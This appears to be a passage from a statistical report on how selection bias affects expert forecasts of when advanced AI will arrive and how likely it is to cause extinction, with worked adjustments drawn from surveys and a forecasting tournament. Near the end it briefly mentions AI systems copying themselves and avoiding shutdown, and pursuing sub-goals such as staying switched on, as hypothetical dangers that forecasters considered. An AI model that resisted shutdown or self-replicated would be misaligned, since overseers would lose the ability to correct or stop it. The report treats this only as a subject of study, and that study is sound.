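A direct way to find out what non-respondents think is to pick some at random and try much harder to get an answer. In theory this works very well. Suppose that after the 2023 survey, a researcher got replies from all of 100 randomly chosen non-respondents, and 30 of them held a view shared by 51% of respondents (an invented result). The estimate for everyone contacted would be 15% × 51% + 85% × 30%, or 33%, give or take about 8 points. The 100 replies would have narrowed the range from 85 points to about 15.

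Müller and Bostrom tried this with their own survey. They worried that people who thought human-level AI unlikely, or the whole idea confused, would be less likely to answer. They picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from the conference on the philosophy and theory of AI and 17 from the most-cited authors. They pressed all 28 by personal email to respond, and three did.

The two most-cited authors who replied expected human-level AI earlier than both the mean and the median of those in their group who had already answered. The one conference participant expected it earlier than the conference group's mean but later than its median. (The published differences between this person's even-odds date and the group's mean and median are inconsistent, since one implies 2083 and the other 2103.) Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected later dates, but said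 the sample was too small for a confident judgement.

Three people are very little evidence, and they weren't a random sample, because 25 of the 28 still didn't answer. The three who answered may resemble the original respondents more than they resemble the other 25. A much larger follow-up with the same response rate would have the same problem. If only 11% of the non-respondents to the 2023 survey answered a follow-up, the worst-case range would still be about 76 points wide, however many the researchers approached.

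Müller and Bostrom learned why one person refused. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI who had been a keynote speaker at the conference, told them, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". He thought any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided. His opinion of the subject clearly decided whether he answered, and weighting the responses by age, employer or citations would not have represented him. Their letter asked for answers even from people who thought the exercise futile, but it also announced that the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book *Superintelligence*. The 2023 invitation was vaguer and gave sceptics less to object to.

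### Who became an AI researcher

Even if all 18,459 people on the mailing list had answered the 2023 survey, it would have included only people who had chosen to do AI research and succeeded in publishing it, just as a complete survey of homeopaths would include only people who chose homeopathy. None of the repairs corrects for this earlier selection, because they all aim to estimate the opinion of the people on the list.

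One could try to apply the same methods to entry into the field. Suppose that a million people had the talent to become AI researchers and 20,000 of them did (invented numbers). Even if every researcher answered and 51% held some view, the worst-case range for the whole million would run from 1% to 99%. Reweighting would require knowing which traits drew people into the field, and those traits would have to explain the whole connection between entry and opinion. Heckman's method would require something that made people more likely to become AI researchers without affecting their views on AI.

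Survey nonresponse also differs from selection into a field in a way that better data on entry wouldn't remove. A researcher who ignores a survey has an informed opinion that nobody recorded. A chemist who never entered AI research may have an opinion about AI too, but an outsider trying to learn what the evidence supports needs the opinion she would have had after ten years of studying AI. She never formed that opinion, so no survey could collect it.

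An experiment could better show how training in AI changes people's minds. If a university had too many applicants for a graduate programme in AI and chose among them by lottery, researchers could compare the later opinions of those who won and those who lost. But everyone in the lottery would have applied, so the comparison would not show how the training would affect people who had never wanted it.

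## Adjusting estimates of when advanced AI will arrive

One way to estimate how much selection has affected forecasts is to compare groups that were selected more or less strongly. *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, an undated AI Impacts analysis from about 2015, did this for forecasts of human-level AI. AI Impacts reasoned that optimists about AI are more likely to enter the field, and that researchers who think human-level AI is feasible soon are more likely to specialise in artificial general intelligence (AGI). AI researchers' forecasts should therefore tend to be too early, and AGI researchers' forecasts earlier still.

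The MIRI dataset, a collection of published predictions, fitted this. The median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside AGI did. The other AI researchers expected it earlier than people outside the field did, and futurists expected it slightly earlier than AGI researchers did, though both comparisons involved very few people.

The gap was about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several more decades between AI researchers and everyone else. AI Impacts thought the bias was probably no larger than these gaps, and attributed most of each gap to bias in the smaller, more selected group. AI and AGI researchers had made 29 of the 41 predictions in the dataset since 2000, and 80% of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded targeted them. It therefore concluded that published forecasts were too early by something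 on the order of decades.

### Does the gap measure the bias?

AGI researchers may have expected human-level AI sooner because they knew more about it. AI Impacts acknowledged that this was hard to rule out, and said that any extra information the researchers had would be worth investigating. Futurists' predictions are slight evidence against this explanation, since futurists gave equally early dates, presumably without the same technical knowledge. But the dataset has only six statements from futurists, and they probably became futurists because they expected dramatic change.

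Expertise could also make the bias larger than the gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that selection makes AGI researchers' predictions 30 years too early, but they learn from their work how hard the problem is and move their predictions 10 years later. The gap would then be only 20 years. If their work had instead given them good reason to expect AI 15 years sooner, only 5 years of the same gap would be bias. AI Impacts acknowledged that expertise could push predictions in either direction, so the bias is at most two decades only if expertise doesn't make predictions later.

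Gaps between groups can have many other causes. Grace and colleagues report that in the AI Impacts surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected human-level AI significantly sooner than those who took it in North America. This difference alone doesn't show that either group is biased.

Placing most of the bias in the smaller group is sound if the two groups came from one population. By the cancellation rule described earlier, if 10% of AI researchers work on AGI (an invented share) and selection explains the whole 20-year gap, it has moved the AGI researchers 18 years earlier and the others 2 years later. (The rule is exact for means and only approximate for medians.)

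The rule gives much less support to the claim about AI researchers and everyone else. The dataset has only six statements from "others," and people who publish predictions about AI without working on it are not a random sample of the public. There is therefore very little evidence for the estimate of several more decades.

### Early dates are more likely to be published

AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* also gives reasons to expect that some predictions are more likely to be published than others. One reason is that people tend to state beliefs they think others don't share. For example, "homeopathy works" got more Google hits than "homeopathy doesn't work", though this probably didn't reflect what most people believed. This tendency favours very late dates as well as very early ones. But someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has more reason to write about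 it than someone who expects it in a hundred, and publishers probably prefer the more alarming book.

The way people record predictions can also favour early dates. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The MIRI dataset included Kurzweil's yes as a prediction but not Kapor's no. Some of this bias is unavoidable. If ten people write books about the year 2050 and each expects AI in a different decade of the century, only those who expect it before 2050 are likely to mention it.

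These effects should be much weaker in surveys, where people answer whatever they are asked. AI Impacts therefore compared surveys with public statements and found that the median date from surveys was later, by less than a decade at a very rough estimate. This difference might justify adding a few years to a date from a book or an interview, but not to a date from a survey. The true effect could be larger, because surveys have their own non-response bias, which may also favour early dates.

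### Three ways to adjust a date

Suppose that in 2015 the median AGI researcher expects human-level AI in 2040, and the median among other AI researchers is 2060. The median is 2070 in a group of outside forecasters chosen for their accuracy on unrelated subjects. AGI researchers are 10% of all AI researchers, and the reliability ratio is 0.25, meaning that a quarter of any difference produced by selection reflects early evidence. These numbers are invented, though the 20-year gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers matches the one AI Impacts found.

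One adjustment is to shift the specialists' date by part of the gap:

adjusted date = specialists' date + share of the gap due to movement in their group × (1 − reliability ratio) × gap

This gives 2040 + 0.9 × 0.75 × 20, or about 2054.

Another is to pool the groups with stated weights:

adjusted date = the sum, over all groups, of (weight × group's date)

If the weights are the groups' shares of the field, the result is 10% × 2040 + 90% × 2060, or 2058. This approximates what AI researchers would have said on average before some of them chose to work on AGI. It also ignores any better evidence that AGI researchers have, so a reader who thinks they know more might give them half the weight and get 2050. Stating the weights matters because otherwise each group's weight will depend on how many statements it publishes. In the MIRI dataset, 13 of the 29 statements by AI and AGI researchers came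 from AGI researchers, so weighting by number of statements would give 2051.

A third adjustment starts from a group that was not selected on the question and moves part of the way towards the specialists:

adjusted date = outsiders' date + reliability ratio × (specialists' date − outsiders' date)

With the outside forecasters' estimate of 2070, this gives 2070 − 0.25 × 30, or about 2063. The table also shows the result for a reliability ratio of 0.75.

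| Adjustment | Reliability ratio 0.25 | Reliability ratio 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Shift by part of the gap | 2054 | 2045 |
| Pool by share of the field | 2058 | 2058 |
| Start from outside forecasters | 2063 | 2048 |

The adjusted estimates span 18 years, almost as much as the gap that prompted the correction. Much of the difference between them comes from the reliability ratio, which nobody has measured for AI forecasts. The methods also correct for different kinds of selection. As applied here, shifting and pooling correct only for selection from AI research into AGI work, while starting from outsiders' estimates also accounts for selection into AI research.

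That makes the third adjustment the best choice if the outsiders have studied the evidence, but their date is a poor starting point if they have only assumed that nothing unusual will happen. Shifting by part of the gap is better when the only comparison group is the rest of the field. Pooling suits a reader who can't tell which group is more biased.

Adding a fixed number of years also stops making sense as the expected date gets closer. In the example, AGI researchers expected to wait 25 years and other AI researchers 45, which is 1.8 times as long. If someone from a similarly selected group said in 2026 that AGI was five years away, adding the 20-year gap would give 25 years, while multiplying by 1.8 would give nine. The proportional correction seems more sensible, because a group that expects AGI within five years can't be 20 years more optimistic than a group that expects it within ten.

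### What AI researchers said later

AI Impacts has since asked large numbers of AI researchers when they expect advanced AI to arrive. In its surveys, high-level machine intelligence means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labour means that machines could do the same for every occupation. The first three rows of the table come from Grace and colleagues. The last row comes from *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, a survey that AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The forecast dates in that row are as reported in a Hungarian news article, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

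| Survey | Even odds of high-level machine intelligence | Even odds of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

(Some accounts give 2059 for 2022, the figure in the preliminary report by Grace (2022).)

The predicted date came 19 years closer after 2016, whereas one might expect it to have receded if excessive optimism had been the main error that year. New researchers attracted by the excitement over AI can't explain most of this change. The largest shift came between 2022 and 2023, and the 2023 survey went to people who had published in 2022, so nearly all of them had entered the field before ChatGPT appeared at the end of that November. The 2023 survey also covered four more publication venues, but researchers from those venues gave similar answers to the rest. Most likely, researchers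 changed their minds after seeing what the new systems could do.

Forecasts of narrower milestones seem to support AI Impacts' original argument more. Of the 18 tasks that researchers considered in 2016, 15 had later expected dates in the newer surveys, which suggests that researchers in 2016 were too optimistic about many of them. But respondents had to give a future date even for tasks that AI could already do, so some of these dates would have moved later even if the 2016 forecasts had been accurate.

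The wording of the question affects estimates as much as any plausible selection effect. In a 2023 survey, the estimated dates for machines being able to do every task and every occupation were 69 years apart, though the two questions sound nearly the same. In the same survey, people asked for the year by which machine intelligence had a 50% chance of arriving gave dates about 17 years away, while people asked for probabilities for fixed years gave answers that implied a date 34 years away. A two-decade gap between groups therefore means little unless both answered the same question in the same format.

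In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) combined the 2023 answers about tasks and occupations and took the median forecast instead of the mean, though he is unsure that the median is the better choice. This gave a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He also found that the result for tasks had been reported far more widely than the much later one for occupations. Someone who has heard only the tasks result, 2047, has therefore received another selectively reported estimate, this time selected from two results of the same survey. The combined result is 26 years later, a much larger adjustment than the less than a decade that AI Impacts allows for publication.

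AI Impacts had made an exception for forecasts that rely on explicit, checkable procedures instead of personal judgement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for RAND, reports that prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power both give central estimates in the 2030s, earlier than the 2047 that AI researchers gave in 2023. If selection had made the researchers much too optimistic, the more mechanical methods would probably give later dates. This is only moderate evidence against such a bias, because the people who build the models choose their assumptions and may have entered forecasting because they expected AI soon. The definitions also vary, and none of these methods has a record of resolved AGI forecasts.

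### Experts and generalists on the same questions

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks experts and the public the same questions about AI. Its account of the project, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes the experts as computer scientists, economists and technologists. The experts expected more progress than the public in 71% of the forecasts, according to Portfolio. For example, they expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate was 10%. But the median expert expected far less progress than the leaders of the main AI companies did.

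Selection could explain why experts expect AGI sooner than the public does, but so could the experts' much greater knowledge of AI. Superforecasters would be a better comparison group because they usually study a question before answering it. If they gave the same date for AGI as the experts, the gap method would provide no reason to move the experts' date later.

Even then, the wording of the question could hide a large disagreement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both groups give a median date of 2050 if AGI arrives before 2100, but experts see a 90% chance that it arrives before 2100 and superforecasters see a 50% chance. Experts would then be giving AGI a 45% chance of arriving by 2050, and superforecasters 25%.

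The makeup of the panel also matters. Economists didn't choose their field because they expected AGI soon, so including them could hide an optimistic leaning among the AI researchers. Superforecasters who agree to answer questions about AI may be unusually interested in the subject. If they base their dates partly on what AI researchers publish, any bias in those publications will affect both the superforecasters' estimates and the researchers' own.

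### Staff of AI companies

The staff of companies trying to build AGI may now be the people most strongly selected for optimism about AI. We can learn little about them from a panel of mixed experts, and surveys of published authors may miss many of them. According to Portfolio, the researchers behind the December 2024 survey think that staff of leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues the survey drew on. If these staff expect AGI sooner than other researchers do, a complete survey would have given a date earlier than 2042.

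*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The polls took place in August 2026 and covered 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*.

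If selection explained the whole difference, people who expect such a discovery would have to be about 16 times as likely to work at Anthropic as people who don't. Selection that strong is possible, since about the same strength could explain why most philosophers of religion are theists. But the staff also build and use the newest systems every day, which gives them evidence the public lacks, and they have a financial interest in the company's success. The poll can't separate these explanations. In another survey a month later, the public's figure had risen to 44%, which lowers the ratio to about 13.

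Some of the other gaps in the poll are even weaker evidence of bias. Anthropic staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their work by 2030, while American workers expected it to be able to do 28% of theirs. But each group was judging its own jobs, and AI may well automate programming sooner than nursing.

Interviews point to a similar divide within AI research. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews from August and September 2025 with 25 leading researchers from universities and companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that AI could cause explosive growth in its own capabilities. This looks like the old gap between AGI researchers and the rest, but 25 interviews can't show how many years separate the two groups' forecasts.

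The most useful comparison for adjusting estimates would be between company staff, academic AI researchers and informed outsiders who answered the same question about when advanced AI will arrive. It should also include what company staff expected before they were hired.

### Would a large discount have helped?

Discounting an AGI forecast by moving its date later makes it more accurate only if AGI arrives after the midpoint between the old date and the new one. Suppose an AGI researcher predicted in 2015 that AGI would arrive in 2035, and a reader added two decades to get 2055. The discount makes the forecast more accurate if AGI arrives after 2045 and less accurate if it arrives before then.

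Current forecasts differ on whether the discount is more likely to help or hurt. In Adamczewski's combined result from the 2023 survey, machines have only a 20% chance of being able to do every task and occupation by 2048. If that is right, the discount will probably turn out to have helped. The AI researchers in the December 2024 survey gave even odds by 2042, which would make the discount slightly more likely to have hurt.

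A large discount on AI researchers in general looks worse. In 2016, their estimate was 2061. Adding three decades, one reading of AI Impacts' "several", would have moved it to 2091, which is closer to the truth only if AGI arrives after 2076. In the 2023 survey, the researchers' average forecast was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and an 80% chance by 2110, which implies roughly a one-in-three chance that it arrives after 2076. The same kind of researchers have since moved their estimate earlier, to 2042. Selection could still explain why researchers gave earlier dates than other people, but correcting for it doesn't remove an error that both groups share, and most people seem to have underestimated how fast AI would improve.

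Recent short-range forecasts are also evidence against a large discount. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, as superforecasters also did on the AI questions in the 2022 tournament. AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders had mostly been slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months typically took between six and 18. That would justify multiplying the leaders' short-range time estimates by between 1 and 3. But Todd, who had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, scored a single period of rapid progress, in which anyone who always expects a lot would do well.

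In November 2026, many people who worry about AI moved their estimates of when advanced AI will arrive even earlier. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four researchers from METR, which tests AI systems, concluded after 11 weeks at Anthropic that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo responded that an "intelligence explosion" would probably happen in 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi put the chance of having AI in 2027 that could fully automate AI research at somewhat below 50%, and thought some people were overreacting.

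These reactions deserve less weight than the same number of independent opinions, because they mostly respond to one report, and Anthropic redacted that report's most important evidence. Mother Jones also describes the people most worried about these risks as a small world, and two of the three prominent figures it quotes are married to each other. It makes sense to count the report once, and to wait for evidence that outsiders can check before treating each new date as a separate observation.

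It may also be hard to agree on when AGI has arrived. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian article, describes an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. By that definition, 22.3% said AGI already existed, while 52.4% thought reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. If the 22.3% are right, each year added to an AGI researcher's forecast of 2035 made it less accurate. But someone who defines AGI as machines doing every task more cheaply than people, including plumbing and surgery, could still find in 2050 that the added years had improved the forecast.

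## Adjusting estimates of how dangerous AI will be

A forecast that AI has a 3% chance of causing human extinction is much harder to check than a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive. If humanity survives, someone who said 3% and someone who said 0.003% can both say they expected that. Correcting such forecasts for selection therefore depends on comparing groups of people. The best comparison comes from the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, whose short-run forecasts appeared earlier in this report.

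### The tournament and its risk estimates

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the organisers brought together superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and existential risk in general. Two analysts classified the applicants by their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements.

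The tournament had four stages, in which participants made their own forecasts and then revised them while exchanging written reasons with a team. Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to pay the winners, so on long-run questions the Institute rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. It also paid bonuses for persuasive explanations. Even so, few people changed their minds. One participant recalled usually waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting nearly everything by the time it came.

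Grace and colleagues list each group's median probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The last column converts it to log-odds.

| Group | Median | 95% interval | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% | −5.57 |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% | −3.89 |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10.00% | −3.48 |
| General existential-risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14.0% | −3.00 |

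The intervals show how uncertain each group's median is, rather than how much its members disagreed. The experts' intervals are wide because the expert groups were small. There were 88 superforecasters, but only 59 experts across AI, nuclear and biological risks combined, and 15 on existential risk in general.

### Which filter could explain the gap?

The AI experts gave extinction about eight times the odds that the superforecasters did. Selection is an obvious explanation, since people who think AI might kill everyone have a strong reason to study it.

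The nuclear and biological experts are a useful check because they didn't go into AI. Their median is 1.68 above the superforecasters' in log-odds, four-fifths of the 2.09 gap between superforecasters and AI experts. If their views on AI are close to unfiltered, selection into AI work could explain only the remaining fifth of that gap.

The four-fifths figure is rough. If the AI experts' true median were 10%, the top of its interval, the share would fall to half. If the median were 0.49%, the nuclear and biological experts would be much more worried about AI than the AI experts.

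A good reply to this argument is that nuclear and biological experts also chose to study catastrophes. Someone who thinks civilisation is fragile might study pandemics or missiles and still give a high estimate for AI. The tournament's results fit this, since participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and disease.

The forecasts about nuclear war show a similar gap. A comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement gives the median chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 as 0.55% among domain experts and 0.074% among superforecasters. In log-odds, the difference is 2.01, almost as large as the gap on AI. So the cause of the gap doesn't seem to be specific to AI. Fields that study catastrophes may select for people who worry more in general, specialists in every kind of catastrophe may learn something that raises their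 estimates, or superforecasters may tend to give low numbers.

Many of the experts also belonged to the same social circle. According to a sentence from the tournament report that another comment quotes, about 42% of experts and 9% of superforecasters had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and that takes AI risk very seriously. With separate medians for people who had and hadn't attended, one could reweight the experts to the superforecasters' 9%. The announcement doesn't give them, but we can work out how different the two kinds of expert would have to be:

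fall in the experts' average = (42% − 9%) × difference between attenders and others

Reweighting would remove the whole gap of 2.09 only if the difference were 6.3, which would mean that attenders gave extinction about 570 times the odds that other experts did. That is hard to believe. If they gave it ten times the odds (an invented figure), reweighting would remove about a third of the gap and lower the AI experts' estimate from 3% to about 1.4%.

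This treats medians as if they were averages and assumes that AI experts attended meetups at the same rate as the other experts. If 80% of the AI experts had attended, a tenfold difference would explain nearly four-fifths of the gap. Attendance is also a crude measure, because some people go once out of curiosity and others absorb the movement's views from blogs.

Another commenter suggested that the tournament selected experts by personality. Spending months on a forecasting tournament is normal for a superforecaster but strange for an academic, so the experts who joined may have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could end the world. The commenter pointed out that 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. Such selection would affect AI, nuclear and biological experts alike, which fits the pattern in the table. To test it, the commenter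 proposed recruiting university staff who work on unrelated subjects, since they would be giving up just as much time.

### How much of the gap to accept

Suppose a reader starts from the superforecasters' 0.38% and moves towards the AI experts only as far as she thinks their extra worry comes from evidence. The share she accepts plays the same role as the reliability ratio did earlier:

adjusted log-odds = −5.57 + share due to evidence × 2.09

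If she credits half of the gap to evidence, she ends up at −4.52, or about 1.1%.

| Share of the gap due to evidence | Adjusted chance of extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38% |
| 0.1 | 0.47% |
| 0.25 | 0.64% |
| 0.5 | 1.1% |
| 0.75 | 1.8% |
| 1 | 3% |

Taking the midpoint in percentage points instead would give 1.7%.

The data don't determine what share of the gap between the experts and the superforecasters comes from the experts' evidence. One reason to choose a low share is that the gap remained after the superforecasters had months to read the experts' reasons, so evidence that is easy to explain can't account for much of it. A reason to choose a higher share is that the superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more than the experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute later checked short-run accuracy and found that the two groups did about equally well overall, which doesn't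 settle the matter.

Even if everyone agreed on a half, the result would be imprecise. It would be 0.2% using the lower ends of both groups' intervals and 2.8% using the upper ends.

### When sceptics and worried experts talked for eight weeks

If the experts are worried because of evidence that sceptics haven't seen, explaining that evidence at length should bring the two sides closer. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes a Forecasting Research Institute project that tested this in April and May 2023. It brought together 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned that it would. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

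Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts, referred by people in the effective altruism community, including staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The organisers picked people because they disagreed, so the size of the initial gap is not evidence about experts in general, and the result that matters is how far each side moved.

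The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. That closed a fifth of the gap in percentage points, but only about 8% of it in log-odds. Some of that movement didn't come from the discussion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said it was because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

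Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably does not explain why they moved so little. The Institute found deeper differences in outlook. The sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often driven less intelligent ones extinct, and were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

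This suggests that prior leanings explain much of the disagreement, and that the sceptics had them too. It is weaker evidence about typical experts and superforecasters, who may be easier to persuade than people chosen for holding opposite views. Some expert knowledge may also be hard to put into words, and would look like a prior leaning in a study like this one.

The participants looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Another informative question for both sides was whether their own peers would change their minds. The Institute thinks participants probably saw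 such a change as a sign that their peers had learned something new. But if people wait for their peers to change their minds, the opinions within each group aren't independent.

The two sides agreed much more about the distant future. Both thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned participants a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

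A large part of the disagreement about 2100 is therefore about speed. Moving the experts' dates for advanced AI later to correct for selection already lowers their estimates of the risk by 2100, because it leaves less time for a catastrophe. Also applying a full discount for worry would correct for some of the same selection twice.

### Do people worry more because they have thought more?

In surveys, AI researchers who are more interested in the dangers of AI tend to be more worried about them. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the question gave a median 9% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, compared with 5% among people who had thought little or very little about it. The first group's odds are about 1.9 times the second's.

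This difference would arise if the case for worry is good and people learn that by studying it. It would also arise from selection, because worried people have more reason to think about the subject. Grace and colleagues point this out and say it isn't clear how to interpret the result.

Their figures on the long-run effects of AI conflict, so they don't help. In one table, 71% of the people who had thought more gave extremely bad outcomes a chance above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought less. In another, the median for both groups is 5%, which is impossible if 71% of one group answered above 10%. The tables also differ on which group was more hopeful of extremely good outcomes. The 9% and 5% come from separate questions about extinction, so they are safer to rely on.

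For the survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, and 111 took part. They rated their agreement with statements about AI from 1 to 5. Average agreement that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated was 3.27 among academics, 3.57 among people in industry and 1.57 among AI safety researchers.

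In Field's survey, the respondents who knew least about AI safety tended to be the least concerned. Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. It refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Respondents who knew the term better tended to agree less that the risks were overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

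A correlation of −0.23 is weak, though, and the safety researchers may account for most of it. They made up about 9% of the sample, and most of them came from a fellowship programme in AI safety, which people presumably join because they are already worried. Their answers about overstated risks were about 1.45 standard deviations below everyone else's. If their familiarity with the term was 1.7 standard deviations above everyone else's (an invented figure), the correlation would be about −0.21 even if familiarity and worry were unrelated among the other 91%.

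Field also randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings. Three warned about AI or other powerful technologies, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Random assignment removes selection, so if unfamiliarity were the main cause of scepticism, the warnings should have raised concern. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but too little for Field to conclude that the readings had any effect. But a reading of under five minutes is a poor substitute for years of study, and only 87 people got far enough to be counted afterwards. Field also warns that experts interested in AI safety may have been more likely to take part.

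Asking whether people are concerned is also different from asking how likely they think a catastrophe is. In the same survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. Some of the sceptics in the 2023 project held a similar view. One said that to people like him or her, a 1% risk was high.

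### Are the numbers worth adjusting?

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, would probably regard all these corrections as wasted effort. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability only by using past cases, theory or their own judgement. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with records of many small impacts. Extinction from AI has no comparable past cases and no reliable theory, so forecasters have only their judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that tournament participants gave and found mostly the same kind of speculation as in everyday conversations about superintelligent AI.

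The AI experts' estimates vary widely. A quarter of them gave extinction by 2100 a chance of 12% or more, and another quarter gave it 0.25% or less. These figures are 4.0 apart in log-odds, nearly twice the gap between the AI experts' median and the superforecasters'. At least a quarter of the AI experts were less worried than the median superforecaster, so the field can't be admitting only people who are very worried. It could still be selecting moderately for worry, because that would hardly narrow the range of opinion.

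A good forecasting record doesn't solve the problem, because it shows very little about how someone handles tiny probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who is identical except that they never give a probability below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, telling them apart with confidence would take around a hundred million forecasts. If superforecasters overestimated very rare dangers a hundredfold, their records wouldn't show it.

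Narayanan and Kapoor think the estimates are probably too high, and that selection is one reason. In their view, people become AI researchers partly because they believe AI can change the world, and colleagues then reinforce that belief. They describe the AI safety community as insular, and say that giving a high probability of doom has become a way to show commitment. They are also suspicious of forecasters, because the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism and worried people may be more inclined to take up forecasting. If forced to choose, they would trust the forecasters over the AI experts, but they think even the forecasters' numbers may be vast overestimates.

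These are plausible filters, but the essay doesn't measure any of them. It also considers only biases that would make the estimates too high. In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor say that they find the reasons for underestimation less persuasive, and that they can leave them aside because people who want governments to restrict AI have the burden of proving that the risk is high. That argument is about what governments may do, and anyone who wants to know how likely a catastrophe is still has to consider biases in both directions. A reader made a similar objection, asking whether policies shouldn't also be helpful on balance if the risk turns out to be high.

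Their criticism is stronger against precise figures such as the 1.1% above. The wording of a question can matter far more than selection. The experts' and superforecasters' estimates differ by only a factor of eight, but Grace and colleagues report that when the tournament's organisers asked college graduates about extinction from AI in two ways, the answers differed by a factor of nearly a million. Graduates who saw examples of very unlikely events gave much lower numbers. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute thought this would affect experts and superforecasters less, but nobody had tested it on them.

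The correction may also make little difference to what anyone should do. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that in a simple cost-benefit calculation, even a 1% risk of a catastrophe on this scale would justify drastic measures, including stopping AI development. They take this as a reason to keep such numbers out of policy. One of the sceptics in the 2023 project concluded instead that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying calls for the same response as a 25% chance. On either view, the response should be about the same whether the figure is 3% or 1.1%.

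### Filters on the generalists

Starting from the superforecasters' median of 0.38% makes sense only if selection hasn't moved it much. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasting attracts worried people, which would make the median too high. But it could also be too low, because generalists who become very worried about AI may give up forecasting to work on the problem, leaving less worried people behind.

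Neither effect is likely to be large if only a small part of the group joins or leaves. Suppose 10% of would-be superforecasters (an invented figure) had left to work on AI risk, and their estimates were as far above the rest as those of the general existential-risk experts. Putting them back would raise the estimate from 0.38% to only about 0.49%. Now suppose the 9% of superforecasters who had attended an effective altruism meetup gave extinction ten times the odds the others did (also an invented figure). Removing them would lower the estimate to about 0.31%.

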